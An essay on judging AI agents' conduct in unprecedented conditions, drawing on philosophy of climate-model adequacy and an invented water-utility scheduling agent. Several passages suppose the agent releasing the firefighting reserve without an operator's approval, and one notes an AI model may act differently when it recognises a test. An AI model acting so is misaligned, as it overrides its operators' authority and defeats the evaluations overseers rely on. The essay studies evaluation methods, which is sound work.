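# Judging AI behavior in unprecedented deployments: what the debates over climate model adequacy teach

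## The problem that climate projection and AI evaluation share

Climate projection uses computer simulations of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice to estimate how the climate would change if people emitted more or less greenhouse gas. AI evaluation tests an AI system (an AI model together with its instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software) to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. People in both fields have to make claims about conditions that nobody has observed, and others often have to act on those claims before anyone can check them. Climate scientists and philosophers of science have argued for decades about when such claims deserve trust.

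Suppose a city water utility wants to hand its daily scheduling to an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own over many steps. The agent would decide when the pumps run, how far the valves open and how much water to draw from each reservoir. It has two safety rules: keep the pressure at or above 20 pounds per square inch everywhere in the network, and leave the firefighting reserve alone unless a human operator approves. Before the utility switches the agent on, a drought sets in that is worse than any in its records, and an evaluator has to judge whether the agent will follow those rules. The question is about the agent's conduct (what it does) rather than its ability, because an agent able to protect the reserve may still draw on it without approval when a hospital's taps are running dry.

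The example is invented, but its parts exist. In *WaterAdmin*, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a scheduler in which a language model reads descriptions of local events and forecasts water demand two to six hours ahead, while a separate machine-learning program sets the pumps and valves. They tested it only in simulation, on a standard 97-node network with pressure limits of 20 and 100 pounds per square inch. Their best version broke the upper limit at a rate of 7.6% and the lower one at 15%. The simulator's built-in controller, which follows fixed rules, broke them at rates of 93% and 3%. The language model's examples were invented events such as social gatherings, dining promotions and sports fixtures. This is a reasonable test of an ordinary week, but it's hard to see how anyone could use it to predict the system's performance in a record drought.

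In January 2026, the two western reservoirs of Corpus Christi, Texas, fell to 10% of their combined capacity, the lowest level in their history, according to the City of Corpus Christi's *Historic Low* (2026). The city's drought plan required no specific operational change at that point because the plan's next step depended on the city's total water supply, 65% of which came from other sources.

It is doubtful whether a utility should hand over such decisions at all. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in systems that run physical equipment. Wen and colleagues also do not let the language model control the valves directly, partly because it may propose actions that break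 the operating limits.

### Two ways to lack ground truth

Ground truth is the observed outcome or agreed correct label used to check a prediction or a grade. AI evaluators say they lack it in two largely unrelated situations.

Sometimes the outcome hasn't happened yet. The drought has not come, so nobody knows whether the pressure will drop below 20. If the drought comes, people can find out from the pressure log, and everyone agrees beforehand on which readings would answer the question.

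At other times the outcome is fully recorded, but people still disagree about how to judge it. Suppose the agent asks the operator for permission to use the reserve, hears nothing for forty minutes, and then releases a tenth of it to the hospital. One engineer reads the log and calls this a breach, another calls it good judgment, and more data won't settle the disagreement. The same problem affects the AI models that now often grade other systems' outputs as acceptable or not. To check such a grader, evaluators usually collect several human ratings for each item and merge them into one "gold" label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) points out that for many items no such label may exist, because the criteria are ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle. Checks that ignore this can pick a grader that performs up to 34% worse than the one an alternative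 method would pick.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests AI models' replies for undesirable behavior, using an AI grader to label them. Six people also labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each one, and their labels matched the grader's in 86.7% of 180 comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71, implying that chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 54%. The human raters agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with the grader. This is reassuring about the grader, but it also means there was no firmer standard than the human labels to check it against.

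Climate science, like AI evaluation, has to judge predictions of outcomes that nobody has observed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, addressed this problem in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). The IPCC wrote that nobody can directly test how well a given measure of past accuracy predicts the accuracy of a projection, because no observed period had changes exactly like those that scientists expect over the 21st century. This problem is different from a dispute over measurements, which climate scientists also have. In the early 1990s, for example, satellite data appeared to show no warming in the lower atmosphere, and later research found numerous problems in the data (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Climate Science*). Everyone involved in that dispute assumed there was a fact to find about what the temperature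 had been.

An AI evaluator can easily face both problems at once, and the climate debate helps with only one. It applies most clearly to rules like the pressure limit, where a log could show whether the system followed the rule. For the reserve rule, the utility would first have to settle what counts as approval.

### What a climate model is

The simplest climate models treat the whole Earth as a single point and fit on one line:

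S(1 − α)/4 = εσT⁴

The left side is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs per square meter. S is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance from the sun, about 1,361 watts per square meter, and α is the share that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. The right side is the heat that escapes to space at surface temperature T. σ is a physical constant. ε measures how easily heat escapes, and it falls as greenhouse gases build up. With ε at 0.61, T is 288 kelvin, or about 15°C. Even this equation combines a constant from physics, σ, with two numbers that have to be estimated from observations, α and ε.

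The large climate models behind most projections are the same mixture on a much larger scale, sometimes with more than a million lines of code. They apply the conservation of mass, energy and momentum to air and water on a three-dimensional grid. The atmospheric grid has about 50 layers, with points roughly 100 kilometers apart in each, and the simulation advances 10 to 30 minutes at a time. A cloud is far smaller than the gap between two points, so the model can't simulate it directly. Instead, it uses an approximate formula to estimate how the clouds in an area change quantities the grid does track, such as temperature and humidity, from the values of those quantities. Climate scientists call this parameterization, and they base the formulas partly on theory and partly on observations.

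A finer grid would remove some of these approximations, and some scientists want to go down to a kilometer. Others object that such simulations would need so much computing power that only a few could be run. Some of the small-scale processes are also poorly understood or poorly observed, which more computing power wouldn't fix. The IPCC's *How Reliable Are the Models Used to Make Projections* ultimately traces most of the important errors to the approximation of small-scale processes. Clouds are a large part of why climate models give different estimates of how much warming a given amount of greenhouse gas would cause. A formula that works in today's climate may also work less well in a hotter one, which is one reason the climate scientist David Stainforth and colleagues treat projection as extrapolation.

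Scientists run climate models with specified forcings, which are external drivers of climate such as greenhouse gases, changes in sunlight and volcanic eruptions. A projection is a statement of what would happen if those forcings came about, not a prediction that they will.

Corpus Christi shows the difference on a small scale. In March 2026, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported that some of the city's newest calculations assumed faster evaporation and no rain for the rest of the year. Under those assumptions, a water emergency could arrive as early as May, rather than in November as an earlier calculation had given. But by late July, floodwater had pushed the expected emergency back to the fall of 2028 (Martinez, 2026, *Floodwater delays Corpus Christi's water emergency until fall 2028*), and at the end of November the supply stood at 40.2% of capacity (Benitez, 2026, *Local water supply hits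 40.2% capacity*). The flood left the May projection untested rather than proving it wrong, because the projection assumed a dry year that never happened.

Climate projections also describe statistics rather than single events. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, nobody can predict the weather on a given day decades from now, but chaos alone doesn't prevent scientists from predicting average temperatures or how often heatwaves will occur. Similarly, an AI evaluator can hope to estimate how often the agent would break a rule, but not which valve it will open on a particular day. That estimate is less reassuring if breaking a rule even once could leave a fire crew without water.

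Each research center builds its climate model differently. If each center also chose its own forcings, nobody could tell why the results differed. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) exists to prevent this. *An evolving CMIP7 and Fast Track in support of future climate assessment* (Dunne, 2025) describes it as an international activity that develops coordinated experimental protocols and helps to distribute and interpret the results. The centers run a common set of experiments with the same inputs, as *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) explains. Some experiments simulate the past, now from 1850 to 2021, so that scientists can compare the results with observations. Others project the future under shared scenarios. The current round, CMIP7, has seven scenarios, ranging from emissions as high as its designers think plausible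 to emissions that eventually drop below zero. More than 30 centers are expected to contribute.

### Ensembles, and what corresponds to what

Nobody knows how to build a single climate model that gives highly accurate projections, so climate scientists look at many runs together. They call such a set an ensemble, and the IPCC distinguishes three kinds by what varies between the runs.

In an initial-condition ensemble, scientists run one climate model many times from slightly different starting points, and the runs drift apart through the climate's own variability. *Uncertainty*, a primer from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, describes two runs of the same model under the same scenario that ended the century 1°C apart in northern South America for this reason alone. The AI counterpart is to repeat a test, because engineers usually build randomness into language models and the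 same drought drill can end differently from one run to the next.

A perturbed-physics ensemble varies the uncertain internal settings of one climate model, such as those in a cloud formula. An AI evaluator can likewise retrain or reconfigure a system and test it again. Wen and colleagues did a modest version of this by comparing forecasts of two, four and six hours.

A multi-model ensemble, such as CMIP's, gathers climate models from different groups. Wen and colleagues also switched between language models from different companies (ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3 Flash). *EUDAIMONIA* uses an ensemble of graders, in which two AI models from other companies rescore the same replies.

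| | Climate projection | AI evaluation | The water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing to predict | The climate | The AI system's conduct | Whether the agent keeps its two rules |
| Tool that predicts it | A climate model | An evaluation: tasks, environment, grader, rule of inference | Simulated droughts and a grader |
| Imposed conditions | Forcings | Conditions of deployment | Less inflow than in any year on record |
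| Conditional result | A projection | The expected conduct if those conditions came about | A rate of breaches, given that inflow |
| Approximate parts | Formulas for clouds and other small processes | Simplified users, tools and surroundings | A simulated pipe network |
| Varied starting conditions | Initial-condition ensemble | Repeated runs | The same drill, many times |
| Varied settings | Perturbed-physics ensemble | Retrained or reconfigured versions | Longer or shorter demand forecasts |
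| Different models | Multi-model ensemble | Different AI models or graders | Another company's language model, or a second grader |

These pairings are inferred from how the two fields work and appear in none of the works named so far. They fit badly in one place, because climate scientists have only one Earth and so always vary the tool when they build an ensemble, while AI evaluators can run the very system they want to predict. A hundred drills with the utility's agent give a hundred direct samples of its conduct, at least in a simulated drought, which is better evidence than any climate scientist has. A drill with another company's AI model is a bit like looking at a different planet. It may provide some evidence about AI agents in general but very little about the one the utility bought. Changing the grader is the variation in the table closest to what CMIP does.

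In other respects, climate scientists are better off. Their models rest on conservation laws, and AI evaluators have nothing comparable. The climate also doesn't change its behavior when it is simulated, whereas an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and act differently. So the table doesn't show whether an evaluation is what the philosopher Wendy Parker calls adequate for purpose, meaning that it will do the particular job someone wants it for.

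### Why aviation and medicine help less here

AI researchers more often look to aircraft, cars and drugs for lessons. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) make a good case for doing so in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. Aircraft designers begin with simulations, and drug developers test in stages so that few people are at risk early on. Neither field relies on getting everything right before release. Some drug side effects are nearly impossible to anticipate, so doctors, patients and manufacturers report them to public databases. Reports to one American database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17.

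Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits. People use generative AI for an open-ended range of purposes, and the same input can produce different outputs. They propose monitoring AI systems after release and using the results to revise the tests, which seems right for most of what an AI system does day to day.

The drought is a harder case. The drug record is so useful because it comes from real patients taking the real drug, which is the condition regulators care about. The early predictions can be mediocre because they are corrected as outcomes arrive. When a dangerous condition is rare, engineers can often produce it on purpose, as when a test pilot shuts down an engine in flight. A utility can't produce a record drought, and by the time one arrives, the developer may well have replaced the AI model, so the old logs would come from a different system.

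Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain the statistical problem in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If an AI system answers 60% of the questions in a standard test set correctly, it will probably score about the same on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set. The same limit applies to the utility's logs. If the agent worked through 1,000 ordinary days without a breach, and the days were independent, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the breach rate on such days is below about 0.3%. To apply that figure to the drought, the evaluator would need a separate reason to think the agent behaves the same way when water runs short.

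## Adequacy for a stated purpose

Earth scientists once hoped to certify a simulation as "verified" or "validated" before anyone relied on it. These words were especially common in work on a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a simulation of a natural system.

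To verify a statement is to show that it is true, and outside logic and mathematics this would require knowing everything that could affect the outcome. Oreskes and colleagues imagine a writer who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise a paper. It rains and she goes out, so her statement looks false, but she had meant it and left only because her mother had died. A correct prediction also proves little, because she may be at home on a sunny day, having chosen to work.

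Groundwater simulations have the same weakness. Hydrologists measure the rock in a few places and assume its properties elsewhere. Different assumptions can reproduce the same measurements, and two mistakes can cancel out without anyone noticing. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked old groundwater predictions. None of the simulations had predicted accurately, and modelers had fitted several of them to records too short to include the full range of natural conditions.

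On this account, scientists can only confirm a simulation, which means making it more probable that its assumptions are sound. The degree of confirmation grows with the number and variety of successful tests. Oreskes and colleagues add that the same is no doubt true of many AI models. This is one of the few places where anyone in the debate makes the comparison, although AI in 1994 was very different.

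They do accept that someone may verify an algorithm inside a program. So the utility might prove that its control code keeps the reserve valve shut until an operator enters a key. Such a proof would not cover what a language model writes to that operator during a drought, or how the operator responds.

### What a good fit confirms

Lloyd and Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Climate Models*, disagreed about what it supports when a climate model matches observations. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd thinks it supports the model itself, and that climate models have more support than people usually recognize. The models reproduce rainfall, winds, ocean currents and the advance and retreat of the monsoons, as well as average temperature. They also reproduce the observed change in the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere. Nobody had used that change to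 build the models, so they could not have been tuned to match it.

Lloyd values matches on a variety of variables because a climate model that gets one variable right often gets another wrong, so each further match is new evidence. Suppose a match on ocean temperature and a match on air pressure are each three times as likely if a climate model is sound as if it isn't. If the two matches are independent, seeing both multiplies the odds that the model is sound by nine. Lloyd also counts agreement among different climate models as evidence, along with support for a model's parts, such as cloud formulas that scientists have checked against field measurements.

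Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, replied that these matches can confirm only the hypothesis that a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose. The people who build a climate model already know that some of its assumptions are false, so it makes little sense for them to become more confident that the model as a whole is true. People who think they have confirmed the model may also go on to trust results that the evidence did not test. Parker (2017), in *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models*, warns of this "confidence creep".

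The two are closer than this makes them sound. Lloyd accepts that people should judge a climate model relative to their purposes. Parker, in her part of Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker's *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, accepts that a broad range of successes is a reason to think the equations capture the main physical processes. What she denies is that the credit carries over automatically to a new task, and this seems right. Climate scientists have given some climate models less weight in estimates of future warming but not for other variables, a practice discussed in *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*

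An AI developer might show the utility that its agent has scheduled deliveries, staffed hospitals and run pumps through ordinary summers. Lloyd's argument gives such a varied record some weight. But unless some of those jobs gave the agent a strong reason to break a rule, the record, like the 1,000 ordinary days, is weak evidence of how the agent would handle the firefighting reserve.

### Parker's two definitions

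Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, takes a purpose to be a goal, such as predicting or explaining something, and gives two definitions:

- Adequacy in an instance: a tool M is adequate for purpose P in an instance of use I if and only if using M in I results in the achievement of P.
- Adequacy in a type of use: a tool M is adequate for purpose P in a type of use C if and only if, in uses of type C, the user is very likely to achieve P.

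Suppose a scientist uses a climate model to ask whether human emissions caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often mislead the scientist about other changes in the climate. To be adequate for a type of use, a model must be reliable, meaning that it is very likely to achieve its purpose when used that way. Parker doesn't specify how likely "very likely" is, because that depends partly on how much is at stake.

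Adequacy in a type of use depends on what would happen if a tool were used that way, so a tool can be adequate even if no one ever uses it that way. This makes the definition suitable for unprecedented conditions. Parker also intends both definitions to cover tools other than scientific models, so they can apply to an evaluation of an AI system.

Whether a tool is adequate depends on the combination of the target that someone wants to learn about, the user, the method, the circumstances of use and the goal. A tool can therefore represent its target accurately and still be inadequate. A physical model may be so sensitive that vibrations in the room disrupt it, or a set of equations may be so complicated that its users can't find the explanation in it.

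Adequacy has no degrees, because the user either achieves the goal (or is very likely to) or doesn't. Parker calls the property that comes in degrees "fitness." Some goals can be ranked from the minimum acceptable result to the best one, and a tool is fitter if it is adequate for a higher-ranked goal. Her example is teaching geography to high school students, where any gain in knowledge counts as success but a larger gain is better. An evaluator who is 60% sure that a tool is adequate is expressing confidence, which is different from both adequacy and fitness.

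### The utility's evaluation in five parts

The table sets Parker's example of a storm-surge forecast beside an invented evaluation for the water utility.

| | Storm-surge forecast | The utility's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The rise in sea level along the US coast near a hurricane | The agent's conduct in a drought with inflow 30% below the lowest on record |
| User | Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center | The utility's own water engineer, who knows which operators may approve use of the reserve |
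| Method | The forecasters' set procedure | Simulate 1,000 separate drought days, read the logs, and pass the agent if it breaks a rule on four days or fewer |
| Circumstances | No power cuts, and a climate like today's | An up-to-date map of the pipes, and no change to the agent after the test |
| Goal | Predict whether the water will pass set danger levels within 48 hours | Fail an agent that would break a rule on 1 drought day in 100 or more, and pass one that would do so on 1 in 500 or fewer |

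The drought is part of the target because it is part of what the engineer wants to know about. The circumstances are those in which the engineer uses the evaluation. Approval here means a recorded "yes" from the operator on duty, so forty minutes of silence doesn't count.

Suppose "very likely" means at least 90%. If the simulated days are independent, an agent that breaks a rule on 1 day in 100 has about a 3% chance of passing, and an agent that breaks one on 1 day in 500 has about a 95% chance. The evaluation therefore meets its goal as far as random variation is concerned. For agents between the two rates, the utility has decided to accept either result. This arithmetic doesn't show that a simulated drought day resembles a real one, which is much harder to establish.

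Whether an evaluation is adequate can also depend on who uses it. In one case, the agent breaks a rule on 12 of the 1,000 days, and on nine of those days a maintenance supervisor had told it to go ahead. The engineer knows that the supervisor has no authority over the reserve, and therefore counts 12 breaches and fails the agent. An outside contractor who takes the supervisor's word as approval counts three and passes it. If contractors usually make this mistake, the evaluation is inadequate when they use it, even though the simulator, the agent and the pass mark are the same.

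A change of circumstances can also undermine the verdict. Suppose the developer replaces the underlying AI model a week after the test without telling the utility. The engineer did everything correctly, but the verdict now applies to an agent that no longer runs the pumps.

The goal matters as much, because the city may care more about getting through a 120-day drought without a breach than about the daily breach rate. An agent that breaks a rule on 1 day in 500 will probably pass the evaluation, but if the days are independent, it has about a 21% chance of at least one breach over the 120 days. So an evaluation that is adequate for judging the daily rate, still assuming a good simulator, is not adequate for promising a drought without breaches.

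The same numbers give a ranking for fitness. Agents that break a rule on 1 day in 10 are easier to catch than those that break it on 1 day in 100, which are easier to catch than those that break it on 1 day in 1,000. With 1,000 simulated days, the engineer can reliably catch the first two kinds but not the third, because an agent with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of getting through without a breach. An evaluation with 3,000 days could catch such agents more reliably, which would make it fitter in Parker's sense.

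### Conduct depends on more than the AI model

The utility's engineer tests the whole agent, but many published benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) aim to measure the AI model inside it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that such results can't by themselves support claims about a deployed system. They write conduct as a function of three things. Some of their letters mean something else in Parker's definitions, so it is clearer in words:

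conduct = f(AI model, scaffold, setting)

The scaffold is everything in the AI system except the AI model, including the user interface. The setting covers the people who use the system, their task and the oversight they work under. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two medical systems built on the same AI model. One answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. No test of the AI model alone could reveal this difference in conduct.

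In Parker's terms, all three inputs help define the target. Her "user" is the person who uses the evaluation, who may never use the deployed system. The utility needs to describe both the operators in its setting and the engineer who runs the test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues then asked what current benchmarks measure. Two trained coders scored 16 of them from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of interaction, such as asking for missing information and remembering what a user said earlier. None measured whether a system helps its user check an answer, and only one even partly measured whether the user can steer how the system works. This gap would matter to an operator who has to check the agent's figures before releasing the reserve.

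The coders agreed on 120 of 128 scores, but one disagreement was relevant to the main finding. One coder gave the HELM benchmark partial credit for helping users check answers, but the final score was zero under a rule that resolved borderline cases conservatively. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that a list of aspects from another research tradition would have produced a different audit.

Two benchmarks in the audit illustrate how much the method matters. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, where people can chat with AI models over several turns. Yet the coders gave Chatbot Arena 4 out of 16 points and Arena-Hard only 1, because Arena-Hard leaves out most of the interaction.

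The same paper reports an experiment that tested three AI models with four scaffolds, or sets of written instructions. One was a plain chatbot prompt. The other three told the model, respectively, to ask for missing details, to propose a plan and wait for confirmation, and to state its uncertainty and help the user check its answer. The researchers gave each combination of model and scaffold the same 15 medical, legal and technical prompts, which produced 180 transcripts. Three of the prompts already included the necessary details. Two coders scored all the transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced each one.

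On the 12 incomplete prompts, the checking scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping the user check answers from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every scaffold. Llama 4 Scout scored 1.25 with the plain prompt and 0.50 with the checking scaffold, but its differences across the four scaffolds could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

The exact figures deserve little weight because each average comes from 12 transcripts, no real users took part, and GPT-4o was already two years old. The experiment varied the AI model and the scaffold but barely changed the setting, so it supports only part of the formula. Still, the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is large enough to show that a scaffold won't necessarily work the same way on a different AI model. If the utility's developer has written a prompt that makes one agent wait for approval, the utility should retest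 that prompt after any change of AI model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also suggest that evidence from a lower level, such as a test of the AI model alone, gives an upper bound on how well the deployed system will do. Their own data seem to conflict with this, since Claude did much better with a good scaffold than with a plain prompt. Their reporting template is more useful. It has a developer name the AI model, scaffold and setting that the evidence covers, and write "not measured" where that is true.

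### How to assess adequacy

Parker describes several ways to find out whether a tool is adequate, including looking at how it is built. A climate model that treats the ocean as a motionless slab can't show how ocean currents will change, whatever its other successes. Similarly, if the utility's simulator has no hospital and no operators, the engineer can reject it as a test of the reserve rule without running it.

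Evaluators can also test components. Parker's main real-world example is a simulation that Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands through the end of this century. They checked, for example, whether the water-distribution component correctly showed when past lake levels had crossed damage thresholds. The utility could likewise compare simulated pressures with its own sensor records, and the grader's labels with the engineer's.

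A direct test uses the tool in a sample of the situations that matter and checks whether the user achieves the goal. Someone who wants to forecast the output of a wind farm can make forecasts for many days and compare them with the power produced. The result is stronger if the sample is large and the days weren't unusually easy to forecast.

An evaluation for unprecedented conditions can't be tested directly. A direct test of the utility's evaluation would compare its verdicts with what agents did in record droughts, and there have been no such droughts. The 1,000 simulated days can't replace that comparison, because they are part of the evaluation being tested. If the drought comes, the utility will learn whether one verdict about one agent was right, but only after acting on it. Climate scientists have an additional difficulty, because at most one of their emission scenarios will happen.

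That leaves indirect tests, in which evaluators use the tool somewhere else and infer from the result whether it is adequate for their purpose. Parker's example is a simulation of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Scientists can check it against the spread of other materials in other places, but if those places were flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the simulation is adequate for the reactor.

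The utility could let the agent make recommendations through an ordinary dry summer while people run the pumps, and compare the rate of breaches in those recommendations with the rate the evaluation predicted for such a summer. A bad mismatch would be a strong reason to distrust the evaluation. A good match would support the parts of the evaluation that a dry summer tests, such as the pipe simulation, but it wouldn't show how the agent treats the reserve when a hospital is short of water.

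The evaluator still has to combine all this evidence, and there is no agreed way to do it. Haasnoot and colleagues answered a series of questions about their simulation, found every answer favorable and concluded that it was adequate. As Parker notes, they didn't explain why those questions were enough.

### Luck, canceling errors and AI without a fixed purpose

If an evaluator tosses a coin and happens to give the right verdict, the coin was adequate in that instance. This looks odd but does little harm as long as nobody treats one success as proof of reliability. Parker thinks luck is unlikely to produce adequacy in a type of use, unless the type is so narrow that it covers only a few cases.

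A high base rate can make a worthless evaluation count as adequate. Suppose nine out of ten agents on the market would keep the utility's rules. An evaluation that passes every agent then gives the right verdict 90% of the time, which is adequate if the goal is simply a correct verdict and 90% counts as very likely. The utility can avoid this problem by setting separate requirements for bad agents and good ones, as the goal in the table does, because an evaluation that passes every agent fails the requirement for bad agents. Parker also allows a goal to include getting the right answer for roughly the right reasons.

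Canceling errors are more troublesome. Oreskes and colleagues treat them as a reason for distrust, because they can make a faulty simulation appear correct. Parker holds that a tool whose errors reliably cancel can be adequate, and weather forecasters routinely correct the known biases of their simulations. Both are right, because adequacy depends on whether the errors keep canceling in the conditions that matter.

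Suppose the utility's simulator produces three low-pressure breaches for every one in the real network, while the grader misses two breaches out of three. In an ordinary dry summer, when all the breaches concern pressure, the two errors cancel and the final count is right. In the record drought, the agent takes water from the reserve without approval on 12 of the 1,000 days. The simulator doesn't inflate these breaches, so the grader catches only four and the agent passes. Checking the simulator and the grader separately would have exposed both errors.

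Lloyd describes a comparison of 11 climate models that all simulated 20th-century temperatures well, although their climate sensitivity (the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) differed by up to a factor of two. The effect they assigned to aerosols, fine particles that mostly cool the climate, differed by up to a factor of three. A model that warms too easily can still match the past if its aerosols cool too much. Lloyd is partly reassured by the argument that greenhouse gases will outweigh the differences over aerosols in the future. That argument reasonably supports the claim that greenhouse gases cause warming, but not a precise estimate of how much, because as aerosols matter less, they also offset less of the difference in sensitivity between models.

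General-purpose AI raises a different difficulty, because people will use AI models for purposes nobody has listed. The definitions still apply, since they refer to the purpose of whoever uses the evaluation, which can be very specific even when the AI model has no fixed purpose. But a developer who wants to know whether the AI model will behave well everywhere has a purpose that covers an enormous number of scaffolds and settings, and tests of a few of them are weak evidence about the rest.

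Parker allows evaluators to first learn how a tool performs in various respects and later ask whether it is adequate for particular purposes. A developer could report how its AI system behaves under specified conditions, and each customer could then judge whether the system is adequate for its own purpose. This division of labor is sensible, but it would be demanding for a small water utility.

### Whether to aim for possibilities instead

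The philosopher Joel Katzav objects to the aim of confirming how the climate is or will be. He argues that this usually demands more than the evidence can provide or leads to unreliable conclusions. He thinks assessment should typically try to show which outcomes are real possibilities, meaning roughly that nobody has good reason to think they couldn't happen, and give some idea of how remote they are.

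Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose. Scientists can ask whether a climate model is adequate for it, and they may be able to answer more confidently than if they asked whether the model can predict something within a set margin of error. If they can't show that a tool is adequate for any goal they care about, she regards this as an unfortunate fact about the evidence rather than a fault in her approach. Her reply answers Katzav's objection to the concept of adequacy but concedes much of what he says about climate models.

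Philosophers still disagree about how far to follow his advice. Corey Dethier, in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, accepts that possibilities may sometimes be preferable to probabilities but denies that they can replace probabilities in general. Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, defends the case against probabilities, even given recent improvements in how scientists estimate them.

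A test that shows only what is possible is most useful to the utility when it finds a breach. One breach in a realistic simulated drought is enough to show that the agent might drain the reserve, and that could justify a physical lock on the valve. If the test finds no breaches, the agent still may or may not keep the rules, which the utility knew beforehand. A decision that depends on whether breaches happen on 1 day in 100 or 1 in 500 needs an estimate of the rate.

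An evaluator who can't justify such an estimate could offer the result of the best available evaluation instead, but that result may not be useful. Smith (2009), in *When Might a Climate Model Prove Fit-for-Purpose?*, makes the equivalent point about climate models, calling the claim that the best available one always gives useful numbers "difficult to justify if not irrational". Switching to an easier goal is more honest than offering the best available result, but it can also mislead people who rely on the answer if they don't notice the switch. Oreskes and colleagues discuss a hydrologist's suggestion that evaluators relax a performance standard when the data could never meet it, and they ask who decides what is acceptable. In the utility's case, the evaluator probably shouldn't decide alone, because the people who depend on the firefighting reserve would face the consequences of a lower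 standard.

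## Does past accuracy support projections beyond the record?

A common indirect test of a climate model is whether its simulation of the years since 1850 reproduces the measured warming. A good match is better than a bad one, but Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007) argued in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* that it gives only limited confidence in projections for the rest of this century.

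### The argument from extrapolation

Stainforth and colleagues' first premise is that the future climate will be in a state nobody has experienced. According to UCAR's *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive* (2020), the air held about 285 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialization and about 410 in 2020, and could hold 1,000 by 2100 if nobody limits emissions. Each doubling has roughly the same warming effect, and the record covers about half a doubling, while the high-emission future would reach about 1.8 doublings. Stainforth and colleagues write that even a forecasting system with known reliability for the 20th century would have no demonstrable reliability for the 21st.

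The second premise is that research centers replace a climate model long before the decades it projects have passed. They therefore can't repeat the cycle of forecasting, checking and improving that other forecasters depend on.

The third is that past data guided how climate models were built. Modelers already know the estimates of older climates and how much the planet warmed in the 20th century. A model's agreement with those data is therefore not an independent test, even if nobody deliberately tuned it to match them.

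Together, the premises imply that scientists learn more when a climate model fails to reproduce the past than when it succeeds. A failure means there is a fault to look for. They learn less from a success because a faulty model might also have matched the past, and conditions will change.

Weather forecasters have much more evidence of past accuracy than climate modelers do. Their archive pairs each forecast with the weather that followed, and it grows every day. If it rained on only 600 of the 1,000 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster can lower the next such forecast to 60%. Tomorrow's weather will also usually resemble something in the archive, which is why Stainforth and colleagues regard weather forecasting as closer to interpolation. Knutti (2017) lists the same contrast among the arguments against weighting climate models by their past performance.

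This archive lends some support to climate models, since their atmospheric components grew out of weather forecasting. But it only tests processes that play out over days, so it can't test slow changes in the deep ocean or the ice sheets.

Stainforth and colleagues distinguish model uncertainty from model inadequacy. Model uncertainty means nobody knows which settings or approximate formulas would give the most informative results. Scientists can explore it by running many versions of a model with different settings, called a perturbed-physics ensemble. Across 408 versions of one climate model, doubling carbon dioxide changed winter rainfall around the Mediterranean by between −28% and +20%. Model inadequacy means no available combination of settings would reproduce everything relevant about the real climate, because the model lacks some processes and its grid is too coarse for others. Trying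 more settings won't show how much these flaws affect the results.

They illustrate this with a person who has always lived in Spain and then visits South Africa. The visitor may expect different speed limits but never consider that people there drive on the left. The water utility has the same difficulty. Its engineer can vary the length and severity of a simulated drought but can't include a kind of emergency that nobody has thought of.

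For this reason, Stainforth and colleagues reject giving more weight to climate models that match the past better. If one model misses an observed average by five standard errors and another by seven, a weighting formula may give the first more weight, although neither is realistic. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) notes that some weighting methods have done well in "perfect model" tests, in which scientists treat one climate model as if it were the real world and use the others to predict its future. It also gives the objection that climate models share limitations. Success at predicting one another is therefore weak evidence that they can predict the Earth.

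### Reasons that fall short of proof

The premises are hard to dispute, but they don't make every projection equally doubtful. Stainforth and colleagues themselves treat the global average temperature as a partial exception, because much simpler calculations of the Earth's energy balance give results consistent with the models'.

Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017), in *Building confidence in climate model projections*, give a more general account of how such support works. They complain that measures of fit reveal little about what the fit implies for the future. In their account, scientists can argue that a climate model is adequate for a long-term projection by appealing to how well its results match observations, how well they agree with those of other climate models, and how well background knowledge supports the model. These are reasons that further information can strengthen,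 but even all three together don't prove adequacy.

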